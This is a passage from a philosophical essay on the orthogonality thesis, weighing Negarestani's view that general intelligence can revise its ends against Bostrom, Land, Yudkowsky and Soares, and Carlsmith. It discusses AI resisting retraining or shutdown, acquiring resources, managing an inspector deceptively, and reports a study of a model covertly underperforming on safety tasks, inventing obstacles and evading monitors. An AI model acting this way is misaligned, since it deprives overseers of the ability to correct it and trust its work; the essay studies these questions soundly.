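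Suppose one factory has an 80 per cent chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and otherwise produces nothing, while a second is certain to produce 700 staples. An agent that counts paperclips values the first factory at 800 and the second at 0. If its designer makes it count staples instead, the values become 0 and 700, and it chooses the second factory, although its forecasts and its skill at making them have not changed.

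The philosopher Stuart Armstrong uses agents of this kind to defend a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he argues that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, first for impractical theoretical agents and then for physically possible ones. In an online draft with the same title, he says he wants to force people who assume that a sufficiently smart AI would discover the right morality to give positive arguments for that view.

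His theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff's method, which favours short programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI cannot revise what counts as reward. It therefore clearly combines enormous predictive power with a fixed goal, although no computer could run it exactly.

In his Aeon essay, Wolfendale criticises Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, for working on uninterpreted strings of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses are whole programs, which do not divide into beliefs about things like water or proteins, and presumably not into beliefs about paperclips either. AIXI can maximise a number that arrives with its observations, but this does not show how it could care about paperclips in the world. A more realistic agent would need a concept of a paperclip, and Wolfendale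 thinks concepts are always open to revision.

His example is weight. People evolved to deal with how heavy things feel on Earth. For many purposes, physics replaced this practical understanding with the concept of mass, which is defined by its relations to force and acceleration and works equally well in orbit. Wolfendale calls this un-framing a problem. A cook's habits have a frame, since they ignore almost everything that does not affect the food. Early AI researchers found that a program planning an omelette from explicit rules had to be told what was irrelevant, such as that a change in the weather would not stop the egg from setting. Wolfendale argues that language lets people state and change such assumptions, and that this makes human thought general.

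Suppose a machine has the goal of keeping a tonne of gold in a vault, where "tonne" means a certain weight on a scale. If the vault is then moved into orbit, the scale reads zero. The original goal doesn't settle whether the machine needs the same amount of gold as before or can no longer achieve the goal, because its designers never distinguished weight from mass. According to Wolfendale, experience can force us to revise a concept without determining how we should revise it. The machine has to decide what its goal will be, and it can't do that simply by asking which answer serves the goal.

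Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), disputes the argument that a rational agent must keep its final goal, and maintains that a general AI may well change its goal as its understanding of the world develops. The gold case partly supports him. Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to protect its goal, but that reason becomes unclear when the goal does. However, the machine could settle the matter by a crude rule, such as keeping whichever reading is simplest, without considering whether gold is worth storing. Its goal would then have changed without becoming answerable to reasons. A designer might also avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms that later discoveries are unlikely to make unclear.

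### The paperclip agent on both accounts

Suppose an inspector asks an agent that runs paperclip factories why anyone should want so many paperclips. On Bostrom's account, the agent treats the question as information about the inspector. It may understand that the inspector thinks the project is absurd, but it gives whatever answer it predicts will keep the factories open and continues making paperclips.

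On Negarestani's account, if the agent was offering a reason when it answered, it took on a commitment, and the inspector can show that this commitment conflicts with others the agent has made. The agent ought then to revise something, possibly its goal. If it was only making sounds to get the inspector to leave, it was not exchanging reasons at all. Negarestani would then deny that it was a general intelligence, and Wolfendale that it was a person, but the inspector has still left and the factories are still running.

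There are three possible verdicts on the dispute:

- **The orthogonality thesis is false.** To show this, Negarestani would have to rule out the agent that manages the inspector and keeps its goal. He shows at most that it lacks a certain kind of mind.
- **The thesis is true of a lesser capacity than general intelligence.** Planning skill can go with almost any goal, but a mind that answers to reasons cannot put one of its goals permanently beyond question. Müller and Cannon's reading of the second premise fits this verdict.
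- **The two sides use one word for two things.** Bostrom and Negarestani could agree about what every possible machine would do and disagree only about which machines to call intelligent.

The argument does not refute Bostrom's thesis, as he defines its terms, unless the first verdict is right. The remaining disagreement is merely verbal if answering to reasons adds nothing to what an agent can achieve. In that case, "general intelligence" is just a term of praise for agents of a certain kind. But if answering to reasons makes possible some achievements that planning skill cannot, Negarestani has described a greater capacity, and the orthogonality thesis may fail at the highest levels of performance.

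### Does open-ended competence require revisable ends?

To turn his account into a refutation, Negarestani would need a further premise: an agent cannot be competent at an open-ended range of problems unless it can revise its final goals. The argument would then go like this:

1. A superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds people in nearly every field.
2. Work in many fields involves problems that nobody has yet defined properly, so the superintelligence must be able to revise its concepts, its methods and its idea of what would count as a solution.
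3. An agent that can do all this without limit cannot hold its final goal exempt from revision.
4. So a superintelligence cannot have a permanently fixed final goal.

This argument uses "intelligence" in Bostrom's own sense, so he couldn't answer it by distinguishing intelligence from rationality. Wolfendale supports the second step well. He observes that someone trying to compose jazz or find happiness may not know what success would look like, and has to work that out along the way. He says AlphaZero would never think of flipping the board or bribing a judge.

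The third step is the doubtful one. An agent can revise its idea of success in one task for the sake of something else it wants. A paperclip agent that needed money for steel might take up jazz, discover that its first idea of a good solo was too narrow, and develop a better one. It would have changed an intermediate goal, which Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do routinely. To support the third step, Negarestani would have to show that an agent that cared about music or truth only as a means to paperclips would eventually do worse at them than one that could care about them for their own sake.

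That is not absurd, since people who study a subject only to pass an exam often stop asking questions that those who love it go on to ask. But exam candidates run short of time and get bored, and a machine might do neither. Wolfendale says the unpredictable paths of individual lives are a potential source of creative ideas, which would make autonomy an advantage in some work. He does not say autonomy is indispensable, and his view that wisdom and creativity do not entail it counts against the third step.

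## Would an AI that revises its ends be safer?

Negarestani argues that a general intelligence must be able to revise its ends. If he is right, according to Le's summary of *Intelligence and Spirit*, nobody needs to fear a malevolent general intelligence, because a machine with a real mind could update its goals in conversation with people and other machines. The argument applies only to machines with such a mind, and it assumes that the conversation would end well for people.

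### Power without reasons

Even if the paperclip agent failed Negarestani's test for general intelligence, it could still design a pathogen or copy itself onto another company's servers.

Negarestani makes a similar point about current systems in *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2026). He still treats his account of mind as a criterion of rational agency, but no longer thinks contemporary AI is likely to develop as his book describes. A system can act and reconfigure itself without justifying or criticising a commitment. In current systems, he writes, "operational agency can intensify without the rational integration" that he associates with minds like ours.

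The essay responds to a proposal for a "superdark" factory, whose designer would set its founding conditions and then give up control over what happened inside. The proposal assumes that no part of the factory could have a working model of the whole. Negarestani objects that an organisation can lack a complete picture of itself and still know enough to revise how it works. Rational agency, he says, needs "some capacity to reopen the terms under which action was organized". But a factory without that capacity could still be enormously productive.

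In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2025), Negarestani refuses to call a system superintelligent if it cannot bind itself by norms, because doing so would give authority to "a mechanism that cannot be cross-examined". This is a good reason not to defer to such a system, but withholding the label does not make it less powerful. His distinction even makes the near future look worse, since a system's abilities that could do harm may grow without the ability to bind itself by norms, which he relies on to correct them.

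### Revising ends takes resources

An agent willing to revise its ends has less reason to protect its present ones, but most of the other intermediate goals Bostrom lists remain useful to it. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will devote itself to mathematics and a 40 per cent chance that it will prefer restoring forests. It would need energy and computers for either project, so it has a reason to acquire them before it decides. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could not finish deliberating if it were.

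Open-ended inquiry might even lead an AI to seek more resources, since the inquiry would never be finished. In the second part of *The Labor of the Inhuman*, Negarestani says that a commitment should maintain, and preferably expand, "the scope of construction", meaning the range of things that agents can build and rebuild. An agent that took this literally could want a great deal of space and resources.

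An agent of the kind Negarestani describes might also object to some ways of changing its goals. It would accept a good argument but might resist retraining as interference, because engineers can retrain a model without persuading it of anything. It could, though, recognise that its own reasoning might be faulty. In his TripleAmpersand Journal essay, Negarestani asks for procedures that keep claims open to challenge and interventions open to revision. A machine committed to such procedures might let people shut it down, and might limit what it took from them. But an agent could have the ability to revise its ends without that commitment.

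### What would it owe to people?

Negarestani's account offers some hope that reasoners would respect one another. In the same essay, he calls the human a "normative entitlement" that any agent can acquire once it can make judgements. If people build a machine that binds itself by norms, they owe it recognition and must not dominate it or use it as a tool. People bind themselves by norms too, so the machine would presumably owe them the same. It would also have a practical reason to listen to them, because they might notice mistakes it had missed.

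The practical reason would weaken if other machines became better critics. Mutual respect among reasoners also leaves unclear what the machine would owe to an infant, or to someone with advanced dementia, who cannot state and defend a claim. And an agent can take people's reasons seriously and still decide against them. Suppose a machine proposes to flood an inhabited valley to power medical research that it expects to save millions of lives. The residents object, and the machine answers each objection carefully but doesn't change its mind, so they lose their homes even though it has treated them as reasoners.

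Negarestani's inhumanism, the view that a commitment to being human obliges us to revise what "human" means, makes this possibility harder to dismiss. He borrows the phrase "area of maximum risk" from the playwright Howard Barker. The risk, in his view, is to commitments that people have failed to update because they still rely on an old picture of the human, and is "not risk to humanity per se". He adapts Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. After enough revision, the new picture may keep so few familiar features that we should ask whether calling it human is still useful.

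Revising our picture of the human can be fairly mild. When countries gave women the vote, they abandoned an old picture of the citizen without endangering the people it had included. Negarestani seems to have this kind of change in mind. He says in his TripleAmpersand Journal essay that inhumanism is not a licence for "antihuman liquidation", and in the earlier essay he requires the community to assess revisions, a condition that a machine acting alone would violate.

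But keeping biological humans alive is also a commitment, and Negarestani holds that no commitment is permanently exempt from revision. In his 2026 TripleAmpersand Journal essay, he says that intelligence should change what it has merely inherited without damaging the functions that depend on that inheritance. He defines mind by function, so human bodies could count as part of the inheritance, and replacing people with machines could satisfy this condition. He could answer that a community assessing such a revision would never approve of killing people who want to live. That is plausible while people make up much of the community, but less so if machines come to outnumber them.

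### Land's rejection of orthogonality

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose work influenced Negarestani's *Cyclonopedia*, also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he expects intelligence to escape human norms altogether. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes a blog post in which Land claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". These drives, named after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, are intermediate goals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Land thinks every final goal nature has produced is an exaggeration of something that was once useful as a means.

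Le explains how Land gets from this to a claim about superintelligence:

1. Nobody can pursue a goal effectively without intelligence.
2. So anyone who wants to achieve a goal must also want intelligence.
3. Since this is true of every goal, intelligence is what we really want, and our particular goals are means to it.
4. A machine that understood this would put all its resources into improving itself, whatever goal its makers had given it.

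In his TripleAmpersand Journal essay, Negarestani rejects the third step. He argues that needing oxygen to write does not mean he really wants oxygen rather than writing. This is a good reply, because Land uses "want" both for having a goal and for needing something to reach it. Land's claim about nature does not repair the argument either. Parental love may have evolved because it helped spread genes, but a parent can still love a child for the child's own sake. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purposes, he is free to choose his own, which might include loving his neighbour.

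Land also argues that an intelligence that improves itself will outcompete one that does not. Negarestani answers that winning does not justify anything. A trait can be common among the winners without having helped them win, and even a trait that did help them need not be good. But for anyone worried about AI, it matters more whether Land's prediction is true. If machines whose only goal is to improve themselves do win, people will have to live with them whether or not their victory was justified.

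Negarestani has a better answer to the prediction in the work of Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary and early systems theorist. Bogdanov held that selection depends on an environment, and Negarestani stresses that people can remake that environment. Laws that made developers pay for the harm their systems caused, for example, might make reckless self-improvement a losing strategy.

In Land's version of Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi, the pill would make Gandhi much more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee, because he would need the extra intelligence to follow the reasoning behind them. Land thinks that refusing the pill would mean trusting something other than intelligence to decide what to do. Land's version fits Negarestani's agent better than Yudkowsky's does, since that agent cannot know in advance where its reasoning will lead. People who build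 such an agent are more like Gandhi's neighbours, who would have to live with his new values without having taken the pill.

Le defends Land by arguing that reasoners do not choose all their norms. They need intelligence to pursue any end they set, so Le concludes that every intelligent system has a basic drive towards self-cultivation. Systems that neglect it will probably die out. Negarestani also holds that intelligence always tries to better itself, so Le has found a real similarity. But needing something for every project is not a reason to acquire as much of it as possible. Most projects require some money, and plenty of people stop accumulating it when they have enough.

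Le also uses Land's example of Bitcoin, whose network accepts genuine payments and rejects duplicates by a fixed procedure, without debate. He suggests that other kinds of intelligence may be better than human reasoners at separating truth from error, and concludes that "only time will tell". Negarestani replies that Le replaces standards of judgement with a mechanism, then treats objections to the mechanism as interference. The history of Bitcoin partly supports Negarestani. In 2017, a dispute about its rules led some users to create a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. The network's procedure could check payments against a set of rules, but people still had to choose the rules.

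In *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, Chatonsky distinguishes Land's inhuman, which is absolute and outside human beings, from Negarestani's, which is within them and makes rational debate possible. Land and Negarestani both deny that a great intelligence would have to keep the goal its makers gave it, but Land doesn't expect people to have any say in the goal that replaces it. Rejecting the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't by itself imply that such an intelligence would be safe.

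### Fixing goals or educating an agent

One aim for alignment is to give an AI the right goals and keep them fixed. If developers choose well, they can predict what the system will try to do even when it becomes too capable to supervise closely, but the system may resist correction if they choose badly. Another aim is to educate an agent that understands why it should act in certain ways and can contest what its teachers tell it. Such an agent might correct its teachers' mistakes, but it might also reject something they were right about.

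Negarestani favours education, as the story of Kanzi suggests, but he does not want the pupil to become a copy of its teachers. In his launch conversation with Mackay, he criticises tests that use existing human experience as the standard for a general intelligence, and says both people and machines should look for new forms of experience. A developer who adopted this aim could not promise what the agent would value.

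The two aims can be combined to some extent. A judge who thinks a law is unjust may say so in a written opinion and still apply it until the legislature changes it. Developers could likewise train an AI to state its objections and wait for an answer before acting on them. Such a rule would be compatible with Negarestani's view that people ought to update or discard any commitment that prevents revision. The AI could still revise its commitments, but it would have to do so in public, which is what he asks of institutions.

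### Strange goals and safe conduct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that developers do not know how to set an AI's goals in the first place. Engineers train modern systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody writes the goals in. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with tastes that only roughly serve that purpose. Our ancestors' liking for sweet food helped them get energy, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence produced by training could have goals just as far from what its developers intended. It would pursue them by taking the resources people need to live, and people could not stop it.

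Their argument depends on orthogonality because it requires that a superintelligence could keep such goals however well it understood people. It also depends on the claim about training, since orthogonality implies only that strange goals are possible. If Negarestani is right, a machine that began with strange goals could later reject them. That would weaken their case only if the machine came to value people's lives before it had done irreversible damage.

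In *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds that an AI could have alien motivations and still be safe. He thinks it is enough for the AI to follow instructions safely in the situations it actually meets, even if its values would not produce a good world if it had unlimited power. Similarly, an image classifier can sort ordinary photographs correctly even if its concept of a cat is so odd that the image it rates as most cat-like looks like noise to us. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that a superintelligence could remain this reliable, because it would have options that no one had tested.

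Carlsmith's argument is compatible with orthogonality. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, following instructions safely can too. Negarestani's view is more of a problem for him, because an agent that can question all its ends can also ask why it should follow instructions. Carlsmith could answer that developers need the agent to behave safely during particular tasks, and that it might do so without committing to obedience forever.

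### Teaching reasons and hiding objections

Two experiments from 2026 bear on these aims, although neither tests Negarestani's thesis. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the model's score on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits.

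This is encouraging for education, because practice in giving ethical advice carried over to the model's own conduct, while training for the test did not carry over to the audits. But the researchers decided in advance which behaviour was good and measured whether the model produced it. To test Negarestani's thesis, they would need to see whether a model could find fault with one of its own ends and change it because of an argument. They would also need to give it bad arguments, because a model that revised its ends whenever anyone asked would be suggestible rather than rational.

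The other experiment, *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026), investigated GPT-6 Astra after staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. The underperformance was associated with Astra's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

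The experiment measured how much work the model completed, which does not establish that the model reconsidered any of its ends or rejected those its makers gave it. The model may have learned both its doubts and its way of acting on them in training, and a system can resist a task because of a fixed value as well as a revised one.

OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. If the model had refused and said the work could help a dangerous system escape detection, a researcher could have explained that the team needed examples to improve its monitors. The model might then have withdrawn its objection, or the researcher might have decided that the risk was too great. When the model secretly does poor work, neither can correct the other, and the researcher may conclude that a good method doesn't work.

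In his TripleAmpersand Journal essay, Negarestani himself says that a creature able to revise its commitments can produce "better errors as easily as better truths", and that people therefore need procedures for exposing deception. Those procedures also have to make honesty worthwhile. If developers respond to every open refusal by training the objection away, a model could protect its values by hiding its doubts.
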